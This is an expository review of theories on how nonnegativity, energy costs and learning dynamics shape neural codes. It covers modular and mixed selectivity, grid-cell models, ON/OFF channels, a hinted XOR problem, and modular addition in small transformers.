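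The first nonlinear task was inspired by the brain's separate visual pathways for what an object is and where it is. A network received an image of 9 by 9 pixels, divided into nine regions, with one pixel switched on. It was trained to output the region ("where") and the pixel's place within the region ("what"), each as a number from one to nine. The hidden layer had 25 ReLU units, with penalties on squared activities and weights. When all combinations of "what" and "where" were equally common, the units split into one group for each. Networks without the constraints mixed the two.

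Removing one corner combination from the training data left the units separate. The linear theory predicts this, because a nine-by-nine grid without one corner point still encloses the ellipse. Removing more points from that corner produced mixed units, but removing points along the diagonals did not, even when the removed points included one at each corner. Repeating some combinations more often correlated the variables but kept every corner, and it caused less mixing than corner cuts that created the same amount of dependence.

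An autoencoder for three variables behaved the same way, as did one trained on Isaac3D, a set of naturalistic images generated from known factors. The researchers let six of the nine factors vary, which gave 12,288 images, and used Hsu and colleagues' quantised autoencoder with 12 latent units, each with ten possible values. Corner cuts again caused more mixing than the other changes. That network has no nonnegativity constraint, so the result doesn't test the biological constraints themselves, but it suggests that range also matters for other constraints that favour individual units.

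To control the range of the data in the recurrent test, the researchers took small "teacher" networks with two tanh units and random weights, and chose inputs that made the teachers' activities follow a desired joint distribution. "Student" networks with 64 ReLU units then learned to reproduce the teachers' outputs from 10,000 sequences, with penalties on squared activities and weights. The students stayed modular when the teachers' activities became dependent but their joint distribution kept its corners, and became mixed when the corners disappeared. When the corners became sparse but did not disappear, modularity also broke down, though more slowly.

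### Extremes that almost never occur

The theorem requires the network to reconstruct every data point exactly. An extreme combination that occurs once in a million data points would therefore matter as much as a frequent one, because the bias has to cover it either way. A network that can tolerate small errors can instead represent the rare combination badly and save energy the rest of the time.

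Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues showed this with four points at the corners of a square. One point had a probability of 1 per cent and the others 33 per cent each. With a high penalty on reconstruction errors, the network represented all four points and became modular. With a lower penalty, it reconstructed the rare point with some error and mixed the variables. The sparse corners in the recurrent test may have had a similar effect.

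In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues extended the ellipse test to networks that balance squared error against the energy penalties. For these networks, the ellipse depends on how strong the penalties are. In their simulation, the same dataset gave a modular code under weak regularisation and a mixed code under strong regularisation. Predicting how an animal's neurons are tuned therefore requires knowing how often it encounters each combination and how heavily errors count against energy use, as well as which combinations are possible. The weights on error and energy are both hard to measure in a brain.

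### Space and reward in the entorhinal cortex

Two experiments published together in 2019 recorded from the medial entorhinal cortex of rats learning where to find food. In *The Entorhinal Cognitive Map is Attracted to Goals*, Boccara, Nardin and colleagues (2019) trained rats to find three hidden rewards on a board with many holes, at new locations each day. Between 80 and 90 per cent of grid cells had at least one firing field (a patch of floor where the cell fires) that moved significantly towards a reward. Fields close to a reward generally moved most, and those about 30 centimetres away moved little towards it. Changes in the rats' paths, speed or heading did not explain the shifts, which were still present the next day.

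Butler, Hardcastle and Giocomo (2019), in *Remembered Reward Locations Restructure Entorhinal Spatial Maps*, compared free foraging for scattered food with a task in which rats had to remember a rewarded location. They found that the spatial maps restructured to incorporate that location, and that the rats' position near it became easier to decode from the recordings. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues interpret the restructuring as a rotation of the grid that left the cells purely spatial, whereas the cells Boccara recorded came to depend on both space and reward.

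Whittington and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that the distribution of rewards explained the difference. Boccara's rats had reward sites that stayed fixed for a whole day, while Butler's rats alternated between random and fixed rewards. But the group's theorem covered only independent variables, and reward and position were dependent in both experiments. Even with periods of random foraging, some parts of Butler's arena were much more likely to contain a reward than others. The theorem therefore couldn't explain why the code should be modular in one experiment and not the other.

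The range condition can distinguish them. Random foraging made every combination of position and reward location possible, no matter how uneven the probabilities were. In Boccara's experiment, many combinations never occurred on a given day.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues checked this reasoning with linear recurrent networks under the biological constraints. A simulated animal moved around a room with a three-by-three grid of positions whose opposite edges were joined. The network received the reward's relative location at the start and then only the animal's movements, and it had to report the animal's position and its displacement from the reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the others it was at one of two fixed places. The networks kept separate units for position and displacement as the share of rooms with fixed reward places grew. Units mixed the two only when every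 room had fixed reward places.

This explains the contrast as Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues describe it, but the contrast is less clear than their model requires. In their own summary, Butler and colleagues describe maps that incorporate the reward, and Nautilus' *Goals and Rewards Redraw the Brain's Map of the World*, a journalist's account of both experiments, describes deformed grid maps in each. The model's mixed units also only roughly match grid fields that shift a few centimetres towards the nearest goal.

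The explanation works if the grid code adapts to a single day's experience. The rewards in Boccara's experiment moved every day, so over several weeks a rat would have met many more combinations of position and reward than on any one day. The two experiments also differed in apparatus and task. A stronger test would use the same animals and change only the set of possible reward locations.

### ON and OFF channels

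The range condition matters most where pairs of ON and OFF units are inefficient, because such pairs need no baseline. Dorrell and colleagues found the best nonnegative code for a single variable x when a linear readout must recover x exactly but the code itself may be nonlinear.

A single ON unit has activity proportional to how far x is above its lowest value. If the unit's mean squared activity is m before its activity is scaled by α, the total penalty on activity and readout weight is α²m + λ/α². The best choice of α reduces this to 2√(λm).

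Now raise the unit's threshold by a small amount h, and add an OFF unit that fires only when x is at its minimum. The ON unit's cost falls by about 2√λ · h⟨x⟩/√⟨x²⟩. If x is at its minimum with probability S, the OFF unit costs 2√λ · h√S. Splitting the signal between two units therefore saves energy when

S < ⟨x⟩²/⟨x²⟩,

and a single unit is best when S is larger.

Suppose x is exactly zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then 3(1 − S)/4, and the switch comes at S = 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The signal should therefore be split if x is zero 20 per cent of the time, but not if it is zero 60 per cent of the time, because an OFF unit would then be active too often to be worth having.

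This supports a conjecture by the neuroscientists Sterling and Laughlin that sparsity determines which signals have ON and OFF channels. The retina splits its dense signals into these two channels, while many cortical signals are sparse and have a single channel. The evidence so far is a derivation and simulations that match it, and does not include measurements of S for real retinal or cortical signals.

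In this formula, "sparse" means that the variable is often at its lowest value. A signal that is usually zero but sometimes strongly positive or strongly negative is sparse in the ordinary sense, but it is usually near the middle of its range and rarely at its minimum, so the formula favours splitting it. The single-channel result suits quantities such as the presence of a particular feature, because the feature is usually absent and absence is the lowest possible value.

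The range theorem compares only linear codes, and the formula also favours splitting evenly spread variables. The theorem therefore does not explain why the ReLU networks in the corner-cutting tests separated those variables.

### Mixing for flexibility

The leading explanation of mixed selectivity is about computation rather than energy. Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that neurons in the prefrontal cortex combine variables nonlinearly so that later neurons can read out many different functions of them. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) describes this mixing as a signature of high-dimensional representations, in which the population's activity patterns vary in many independent directions.

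Suppose that a light and a tone can each be off or on, with values p and q of 0 or 1, and that a later neuron should respond when exactly one of them is on. The neuron cannot do this by thresholding a weighted sum of p and q. It can if we add a unit with activity pq, because p + q − 2pq is 1 when exactly one is on and 0 otherwise. A unit with activity p + q would not help, because the later neuron can already compute that sum. There are 16 ways to sort the four combinations of light and tone into two classes. A linear readout can produce 14 of them from p and q alone, and all 16 once it has pq. The advantage grows quickly with more variables because, as *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains, the number of possible classifications rises exponentially with the dimensionality of the code.

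The two explanations therefore concern different kinds of mixing. In the linear theory, mixing only redistributes the same information among neurons, so it affects the implementation but not which computations are available. Nonlinear mixing can affect the algorithm, because it lets the next layer compute in one step what would otherwise take an extra layer.

Recordings favour the flexibility account in one respect. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a review, reports that linear mixed selectivity appears only marginally in neural data. If so, the range theorem derives a different kind of mixing from the one experimenters mostly find. The corner-cutting experiments partly address this objection, because missing corners also produced nonlinear mixing in networks whose tasks did not require it.

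In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) recorded from both areas in monkeys performing a working memory task. Neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity were more common in the prefrontal area. The task presented the same combinations of stimuli to both areas, so the range of combinations alone does not explain the difference. The areas may do different computations, as the flexibility account would suggest, or they may represent different variables.

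Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues accept that energy does not explain all mixing. They think flexible readout is probably a key reason for mixing in the cerebellum and the insect mushroom body, and perhaps in parts of the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus. They also regard entorhinal neurons that respond to both position and velocity as truly mixed, because the grid system needs such neurons to update its estimate of position. Other neurons may only look mixed, because they encode a variable that the experimenter did not measure.

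The range and flexibility accounts predict different effects of training. If an animal makes the same linear judgement throughout, the range account predicts that removing extreme combinations of stimuli will increase mixing, but the flexibility account gives no reason to expect a change. If the animal instead sees every combination and has to learn a new nonlinear rule, the flexibility account predicts more mixing, but the range account gives no reason to expect it because the range of the stimuli stays the same.

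## Grid cells as a test of the constraints

An animal can keep track of where it is in the dark by adding up its own movements, which neuroscientists call path integration. For example, after three steps north and one step south, it is two steps north of where it began. Networks trained on path integration are the most studied test of whether biological constraints reproduce the responses of single neurons, partly because the task is easy to define and the brain's responses are unusually regular. Theorists had also proposed a circuit for path integration before anyone trained a network on it, so researchers can compare the trained networks with that circuit.

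Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review twenty years of this work and list four findings that a theory of grid cells should explain:

- A grid cell fires at places that form a hexagonal lattice.
- Grid cells come in modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices are shifted copies of one another, with the same spacing and orientation.
- An animal has a handful of modules, each with a different lattice.
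- Some cells, called conjunctive cells, fire on a grid but only when the animal heads in a particular direction.

### A moving bump of activity

The leading account of the mechanism is the continuous attractor network. Its simplest version tracks heading. Neurons form a ring, each representing one direction, and their connections maintain a single bump of activity that can rest anywhere on the ring. The bump's position is the network's estimate of the animal's heading. Two other groups of neurons respond to both heading and turning, one to left turns and the other to right turns. Each group's connections back to the ring are shifted in the direction of its turn. During a right turn, the right-turn neurons are more active, so they push the bump to the right.

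The model for position replaces the ring with a sheet whose opposite edges join. A bump of activity that leaves on one side returns on the other, so the same neuron fires repeatedly as the animal crosses a room. Conjunctive cells move the bump. Dorrell and Whittington report that connections estimated from spike timing show the shift that this model requires. In mice, deleting a type of glutamate receptor from the region disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells, and the mice became worse at path integration.

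Grid modules make the updating simple because a step north passes activity from a given cell to the same next cell everywhere in the room. With place cells, the active cell and the next step also determine which cell should fire next, but every place needs its own cell. Cells with several scattered firing fields can label many more places, because each place gets its own combination of cells, but the network must learn what follows each combination.

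This explains what grid cells are good for. It leaves open whether nonnegativity and energy costs would lead a network to them.

### Hexagons from nonnegative weights

*Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* (Dordek, Soudry and colleagues, 2016) left out path integration. It simulated an animal wandering around a box covered by the firing fields of 625 place-like cells, all connected to one output neuron. The learning rule moved the weights towards the first principal component of the input, which is the weighted sum that varies most as the animal moves.

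With unconstrained weights, the output neuron developed a square firing pattern. When the researchers set negative weights to zero during learning, the pattern became hexagonal. They measured hexagonal symmetry with a gridness score, which is high if a firing map's autocorrelation looks the same after a rotation by 60 or 120 degrees but not by 30, 90 or 150. Over about 1,500 simulations, the constraint raised the average score from 0.30 to 1.07 and lowered a similar score for square patterns from 0.73 to 0.07.

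The explanation depends on treating a pattern on the floor as a sum of waves. Each wave has a wavevector k, an arrow that points in the direction of the wave and is longer when the ripples are closer together. If identical place cells cover the floor evenly, the variance of the output is

Σ_k |Ĵ(k)|² |r̂(k)|²,

where Ĵ(k) is the amount of wave k in the weights and r̂(k) is the amount in one place cell's firing map. The sum of squared weights is fixed, so the output varies most if all the weight goes into the waves with the largest r̂.

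Dordek and colleagues mostly used place-like cells with a positive centre and a negative surround, made by subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one. For these cells, r̂ is largest on a ring of wavevectors of equal length. Only some wavevectors fit into a square box, and because the box is symmetric, they come in perpendicular pairs whose waves add up to square patterns.

Nonnegative weights can't follow a wave into its troughs. The best they can do is follow the peaks and stay at zero elsewhere, which spends some of the weight on waves that contribute nothing. If the inputs pass only one wavelength, the useful fraction of the squared weights equals the fraction of the original pattern's mean square that comes from positive values:

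| Original pattern | Highest value | Lowest value | Useful fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes (one wave) | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| Square (two perpendicular waves) | 2 | −2 | 50% |
| Hexagonal (three waves 120° apart) | 3 | −1.5 | 64% |

The hexagonal pattern loses less than stripes and squares because it has tall peaks and shallow troughs. Stripes and squares lose half because their troughs are as deep as their peaks are high. Dordek and colleagues proved the limit of one half for stripes and squares in a large box. They also found a hexagonal solution at 51 per cent by searching over combinations of a few waves. Its lead over stripes and squares is much narrower than in the table.

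The same reasoning predicts the spacing of the grid. Three waves with wavevectors of length k have peaks 4π/(√3k) apart. If the surround is twice as wide as the centre, as in the researchers' worked examples, k is about 0.96/σ for a centre of width σ, and the spacing is about 7.5σ. They fitted the line 7.5σ + 0.85 to the spacing in their simulations.

The constraint applies to weights rather than firing rates, because most synapses from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory. The output neuron's activity could still be negative. The result also required inputs that average zero, which the researchers achieved with the negative surround or by using changes in activity over time. Ordinary Gaussian place cells did not produce grids. Their r̂ is largest at k = 0, so the theory does not predict a repeating pattern.

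A version with 50 outputs produced two groups of grid spacings with a ratio of about 1.4, close to the 1.42 measured in rats. But rats have at least five such groups, called modules, and the model never produced more than two.

### Three waves that sum to zero

In recurrent networks trained to path integrate, the constraint is closer to the one in the earlier theorems, because a ReLU keeps the firing rates themselves nonnegative. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, analysed how the patterns in such networks grow during training. Their networks received movements as input and learned to output the activity of simulated place cells with a positive centre and a negative surround. As in Dordek's model, these targets favour a ring of wavevectors. Because the room is finite, only a lattice of points near the ring is available, and nonnegativity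 then determines which waves occur together.

Suppose a unit's activity around its average is u(x) = Σ_j A_j cos(k_j · x). If a preference between waves depends only on u², each wave contributes to it separately. A preference for positive over negative values adds a term in u³, whose average contains products of three waves. Such a product averages to zero over a large floor unless the three wavevectors (or their opposites) sum to zero. Three wavevectors of equal length sum to zero only if they point 120 degrees apart, which gives a hexagonal lattice.

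The average of u³ is 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 for three waves of size 1 with their peaks aligned, and zero for two perpendicular waves. Changing u to −u reverses the sign of this cubic term, so a rule that treats positive and negative activity alike cannot include it. A nonnegativity constraint treats them differently, so it allows the term, which favors hexagons.

In an early experiment that fits this account, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained recurrent networks with tanh units and found grid-like and band-like firing, but many of the grids were square. Their networks also had to output coordinates instead of place-cell activity, so the activation function may not be the only reason for the square grids. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues later reported in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023) that networks with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grids and that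 the trained models fit neural responses significantly better than hand-designed ones.

### A code that movements can update

Dordek and Sorscher both get their waves from the assumed shape of the place cells. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, get them from path integration instead. They require that each movement Δx has its own matrix T, which updates the population's activity g in the same way wherever the animal is:

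g(x + Δx) = T(Δx) g(x).

They call a code with this property actionable. An angle θ gives the simplest case. If two neurons have activities cos nθ and sin nθ, turning by Δθ rotates the pair of activities by nΔθ, whatever the starting angle. The mathematics of groups extends this to position, where every actionable code is a constant plus a limited set of waves:

g(x) = a₀ + Σ_d [a_d sin(k_d · x) + b_d cos(k_d · x)].

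Each wave needs a sine and a cosine, so N neurons can accommodate fewer than N/2 wavevectors.

Many such codes are useless for navigation, so the theory adds two biological conditions and a functional one. No activity may fall below zero, and each neuron has a fixed mean squared activity, which bounds its energy. Different positions must also be distinguishable. The code is chosen to minimise

∬ exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²) χ(x, x′) p(x) p(x′) dx dx′.

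The exponential is large when two positions have similar activity patterns. The factor χ gives more weight to pairs of positions that are far apart, and p is how often the animal visits each position.

With energy fixed, a high baseline leaves less activity for distinguishing positions. A neuron whose activity varies as cos x needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going negative, and the ratio of the baseline's square to the wave's mean square is 2. Adding ¼cos 2x to the wave raises its lowest point from −1 to −0.75, which lowers the ratio to about 1.06. Adding ¼cos(√2x) instead raises the ratio to about 2.9, because the two waves eventually reach their troughs almost together and the baseline has to be 1.25. A single neuron therefore benefits from harmonics, waves whose frequencies are whole multiples of a common base. In two dimensions these frequencies form a lattice, and so do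 the neuron's firing fields.

The limit on the number of waves then produces a module, because a second neuron can have a low baseline without adding any wavevectors if its firing pattern is a shifted copy of the first neuron's. The functional condition produces the hexagonal shape. Very slow waves barely change across the area the animal visits, and very fast ones distinguish positions that are too close together for the difference to matter. The useful wavevectors lie in a band between these extremes, and a hexagonal lattice fits the most points into that band.

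Harmonics help a single neuron but make the population's code more ambiguous. If two modules had spacings of 30 and 45 centimetres, their combined pattern would repeat every 90 centimetres along a shared axis, and the animal could not tell those places apart. With spacings of 30 and 42 centimetres, it would repeat only every 210 centimetres. The optimal code therefore uses harmonic frequencies within each module but avoids simple frequency ratios between modules.

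The number of modules depends on σ, the distance between activity patterns beyond which separating them further brings little benefit. If σ is large compared with the size of the responses, the optimum is a single module. As σ falls or the number of neurons rises, more modules appear.

Dorrell and colleagues checked the argument by removing one requirement at a time. Without nonnegativity, the code consisted of waves with no harmonic relation, and single neurons had irregular, wavy maps. Without the need to distinguish positions, the neurons had large baselines and random combinations of a few waves. Without actionability, their maps had bumps scattered across the floor, like a grid cell's firing fields with their positions shuffled.

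These simulations support the explanation, but the researchers did not prove that hexagonal modules are optimal. Their theory also predicts that neighbouring modules differ in orientation by about 4 degrees, which roughly agrees with recordings. In three dimensions it predicts regular lattices, but recordings from animals moving through 3D space show irregular fields. The researchers also acknowledge an unexplained result by Gao and colleagues, who obtained hexagonal grids without nonnegativity in a model that required small steps in every direction to change the activity by the same amount. Nonnegativity may therefore not be the only route to hexagons.

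### Separating space from objects

Whittington and colleagues tested whether the constraints would separate grid cells from object-vector cells, which signal the animal's position relative to an object. Their simulated animal had to predict its location, whether it would encounter an object, and the best action to take. Object positions changed between environments, so the animal's location in the room did not determine its location relative to an object.

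The researchers optimised the code directly instead of training a recurrent network on long walks. They required the activity at each position to equal f(W_a z), where z is the activity one movement earlier, W_a is the weight matrix for that movement, and f is the activation function. The loss included the same energy penalties as in their other simulations.

With a ReLU, the units split into two populations. One kept the same firing maps wherever the objects were and had high grid scores. The other fired at fixed positions relative to the objects and did not fire when there were none. Without the ReLU, the units formed a single population, each with several irregular firing fields. The separation found with the ReLU held over many random starts when the researchers compared how strongly each unit contributed to predicting space and to predicting objects.

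This result extends the earlier theorems about modular codes to variables with more than one dimension and to a code that supports path integration. It is weaker evidence about nonnegativity in particular, because removing a ReLU also removes a nonlinearity. When the objects stayed in the same places, the grid fields warped towards them, as with the fixed rewards in the previous section.

### The dispute over trained networks

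Sorscher's results suggested that a network would develop grid cells if it had to path integrate and its units could not have negative firing rates. In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, arguing that the grids depended on particular parameter settings and on the shape of the place cells the network had to reproduce. Sorscher and colleagues replied the same year in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, and Schaeffer's group then published two further rebuttals.

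Dorrell and Whittington consider the dependence on parameters interesting but not fatal, because the brain could use the right parameters. They think the shape of the place cells is a more serious problem. Grids appear when the targets have a positive centre and a negative surround, but Gaussian curves describe hippocampal place cells better, and many realistic choices of target produce no grids.

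Sorscher and colleagues present these ingredients as part of the explanation. Their theory identifies nonnegative firing and a centre-surround structure as conditions for hexagonal grids, so a network that lacks either should fail to develop them. Failed networks alone therefore cannot refute the theory, but evidence about real place cells could. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) tested two of the theory's critical assumptions against recordings of place cells, both for single cells and for populations, and found that neither was likely to be true. It concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in the trained networks.

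The evidence so far supports Schaeffer's view that training on path integration with nonnegative units does not by itself produce grid cells, because the training targets must first favour a ring of wavevectors. Sorscher's explanation of why nonnegativity then selects a hexagonal pattern may still be correct, and Dordek's simulations with a different network support this link between nonnegativity and hexagonal patterns.

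To avoid the unrealistic place cells, some later models require equal steps across the floor to produce equal changes in the population's activity, at least over short distances. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) proposes this requirement as a general mechanism for hexagonal grids and tests it in several kinds of recurrent network. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) uses a similar requirement. Its recurrent network developed hexagonal patterns without the extra penalties that the same model needed when it did not path integrate.

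Path integration also corrects a fault in the models that leave it out. In those models, the grids typically fall into two groups whose axes differ by 30 degrees, a pattern not found in animals. Adding path integration aligns them. Dorrell and Whittington optimised nonnegative codes with a fixed total activity to see which requirements matter. With few neurons, the best codes were:

| How the code is scored | Without path integration | With path integration |
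|---|---|---|
| Linear measure of how well positions differ | Place cells with one field | One grid module |
| Nonlinear measure, which favours separating the most similar positions | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several grid modules |

When there were more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells were best in every case. All the codes in the table satisfy the same biological constraints, so the differences between them come from the task, the measure of success and the number of neurons.

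### Matching cells, different mechanisms

Whittington and Dorrell write that recurrent networks trained on path integration learn the brain's mechanism, the continuous attractors found in the fly's brain and the mammalian entorhinal cortex. In their review of grid cell theories, also from January 2026, they reach a different conclusion about standard recurrent networks.

Two groups of researchers found that cells with band-like firing patterns seemed to do the path integration in those networks, which could track position without their grid cells. In 2025, Chu and colleagues explained that the networks split movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems and solve each with a ring attractor, whose neurons fire in bands. The grid cells then arise from the bands because the training targets favour them.

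Both mechanisms use continuous attractors in a broad sense, but they update position differently. In the attractor model of the entorhinal cortex, grid cells and conjunctive cells update a two-dimensional position together. In the trained networks, two separate groups each update one coordinate, and the grid is a by-product. The trained networks can therefore match the hexagonal tuning of grid cells while running a different algorithm. Disrupting grid cells in the mouse experiment impaired path integration, which points to the same difference.

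Networks in which each movement selects a separate weight matrix develop tuning closer to that seen in animals. Schaeffer and colleagues used this design, with ReLU units and a nonlinear measure of separation, to obtain several aligned modules. But these networks can't be used to explain how neurons update position from velocity, because the choice of matrix already determines the update. For the same reason, they can't produce conjunctive cells.

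The theory of actionable codes has the same limitation. Nonnegativity changes which waves the population contains and how neurons combine them, but the code updates position by rotating pairs of waves with or without it. The grid cell work therefore supports the claim that nonnegativity shapes the tuning of single neurons, given the right task and targets. It has not shown that nonnegativity or a penalty on energy use makes a network learn the brain's method of path integration. According to Dorrell and Whittington, no model derived from a task and constraints yet reproduces all four findings on their list.

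## How weight cost and learning speed select an algorithm

Whittington and Dorrell illustrate the stronger claim, that constraints determine which algorithm a network learns, with an example from *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025). That paper adds a hint to the classic XOR problem. The task has only four data points, so the cost of each solution can be worked out by hand.

### Four points and two solutions

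In this version of XOR, a network receives two inputs, x and y, each either 1 or −1. It should output 1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ, which no weighted sum of x and y can do. The hint is a third input, z, of size Δ, whose sign gives the answer away:

| x | y | z | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Δ | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | Δ | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −Δ | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −Δ | −1 |

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases can solve this in two ways. It can use two units that take only z as input, one active when z is positive and the other when z is negative. Or it can use four units, each active for one of the four data points.

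The two networks use different algorithms, rather than different implementations of the same one, because they respond differently to new inputs. For example, when Δ is 0.5 and the input is (1, 1, −0.5), x and y are equal but the hint indicates that they differ. The two-unit network outputs −1, and the four-unit network outputs about 0.56.

Whittington and Dorrell calculate the smallest squared weights that each solution needs. In the two-unit solution, the weights from z are α and −α, and the outgoing weights are β and −β. The active unit has activity αΔ, so a correct output requires αβΔ = 1. The cost is 2(α² + β²), which is lowest when α and β are equal:

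two-unit cost = 4/Δ.

In the four-unit solution, each unit's incoming weights point towards its data point and have length α. Each data point lies √(2 + Δ²) from the origin, so a correct output requires αβ√(2 + Δ²) = 1. The cost is now 4(α² + β²), with a minimum of

four-unit cost = 8/√(2 + Δ²).

The two weight costs are equal when Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. At Δ = 0.5, the cost is 8 for the two-unit solution and about 5.33 for the four-unit solution, because a weak hint requires large weights to produce a full-sized output. At Δ = 1, the costs are 4 and about 4.62, so the two-unit solution has the lower cost.

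Whittington and Dorrell assume that Δ is small enough for each of the four units to respond only to its own data point. This is true for any Δ below √2, which is well above the threshold. They compare only two solutions, but no other solution has a lower weight cost than the better of these. The network's outputs for the four data points, each multiplied by the correct label, must add up to 4. A unit with squared weights totalling c can add at most cΔ to this sum if it responds to both points with the same label, and at most c√(2 + Δ²)/2 if it responds to only one point. A unit that responds to points with opposite labels adds less, because its contributions partly cancel. Reaching 4 therefore requires at least the weight cost of the better of the two solutions.

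### The neural race

Jarvis and colleagues explained the same switch by learning speed. They trained networks of 128 hidden ReLU units from tiny random weights, with no weight penalty. Their analysis builds on *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) and divides a ReLU network into pathways, groups of units that are active for the same data points. Within a pathway the network is linear, which makes its learning easy to describe. If a is the pathway's strength (the product of its incoming and outgoing weights), then

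τ da/dt = 2a(s − va).

Here s measures how strongly the pathway's input correlates with the correct output, v measures the size of that input, and τ sets the time scale. A weak pathway's strength grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, then levels off at s/v. For each pathway, s is Δ/2 in the two-unit solution and √(2 + Δ²)/4 in the four-unit solution.

Exponential growth turns a modest difference in speed into a large lead. At Δ = 0.5, the four-unit pathways grow one and a half times as fast as the two-unit pathways. If every pathway starts at a strength of one millionth, the two-unit pathways have reached only about one hundredth when the four-unit pathways approach full strength. By then, the four-unit solution has removed most of the error that drives learning, so little remains to strengthen the slower pathways.

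In simulations over a range of Δ, the ReLU network's loss closely followed that of the faster solution. The speeds cross at Δ = √(2/3), exactly where the costs do:

| Δ | Cost, two units | Cost, four units | Speed s, two units | Speed s, four units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.00 | 5.33 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.82 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.62 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The two calculations give the same threshold because the weight cost of each solution is 2/s. A pathway whose input correlates strongly with the answer learns fast and also needs only small weights. The agreement between the calculations therefore isn't independent evidence for either explanation.

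### Separating cost from speed

Jarvis and colleagues' networks switched solutions without a weight penalty, so the switch does not require one. Whittington and Dorrell's appendix shows which solution a penalty would favour, but it does not show that the penalty, rather than learning speed, determines what a trained network learns.

Learning speed and weight cost often favour the same solution because training from tiny weights is biased towards simple solutions. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) proves that, on well-separated data, units first turn towards either the positive or the negative examples. The loss then falls to zero, and the resulting weight matrix has few independent directions. But *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) gives a simple dataset on which early alignment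 keeps a network from reaching the best solution, even when it has more than enough units.

Changing the learning speed but not the weight costs can separate the explanations. Suppose that the weights from z have four times the learning rate of the others. The costs stay the same, but the threshold from the race equations falls from 0.82 to about 0.41. At Δ = 0.6, the speed account then predicts the two-unit solution, even though the four-unit solution has a lower weight cost (5.21 against 6.67). A network with a weight penalty might learn the two-unit solution first because it is faster to learn, and later move to the four-unit solution because of its lower cost.

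Learning speed can also favour mixed codes. Jarvis and colleagues trained a ReLU network, without regularisation, to list an item's properties in three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context, and others applied in only one. One group of hidden units became active in all three contexts and three other groups were each active in two, so no unit was specific to one context. The researchers showed that this arrangement learns fastest of those available to a ReLU network with one hidden layer, because a pathway that uses more of the data has a stronger correlation to learn from. With four or five contexts, the context-dependent groups were each active in all but one. The experiment did not include an energy penalty, which might break up these shared units.

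### What the XOR example implies about brains

The XOR example changes the task while keeping the constraints the same, so it shows that the best algorithm under a fixed weight cost depends on the task. Showing that a constraint selects the algorithm requires holding Δ fixed and changing the constraint.

An extension of Whittington and Dorrell's calculation also penalises the network's mean squared hidden activity, at the same rate as its squared weights. The two-unit solution has lower activity, so the extra penalty favours it and lowers the threshold from 0.82 to about 0.69. At Δ = 0.75, the solution with the lowest total penalty uses four units if only weights are penalised, but two if activity is penalised as well. A penalty on firing can therefore change which algorithm has the lowest total penalty, although a trained network might not find that algorithm.

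This supports the stronger claim in principle, but it is not specific to biology. ReLU units and squared-weight penalties are standard in machine learning, so engineered networks are subject to the same penalties. Nonnegativity matters little here, because the four-unit solution needs a nonlinear activation function, but networks of tanh units with biases can also solve XOR. The calculation also can't predict which solution a brain would learn until we know the brain's actual penalties.

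### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is a better-studied case in which training selects an algorithm. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. When p is 12, as on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small transformers that had learned this task. (Transformers are the architecture behind current language models. Their attention mechanism lets the network combine information from different positions in the input.) The transformers represent each number as a point on a circle,

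a → (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p,

where k is a whole number that sets how many times the circle wraps around as a runs from 0 to p. They then add the angles using the identity

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and its counterpart for the sine. Each possible answer c gets a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that one circle is not enough because neighbouring answers score almost as high as the correct one. With p = 59 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994. If the network adds the scores from three circles, with k = 3, 15 and 17, the correct answer scores 3 and its neighbours score only 0.69.

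These networks first fit their training examples perfectly while failing on new ones, and generalise only much later, a pattern called "grokking". Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, formation of the Fourier circuit, and a cleanup phase that removes the memorised solution. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the sudden improvement on new examples comes during cleanup, after the components of the general solution have formed.

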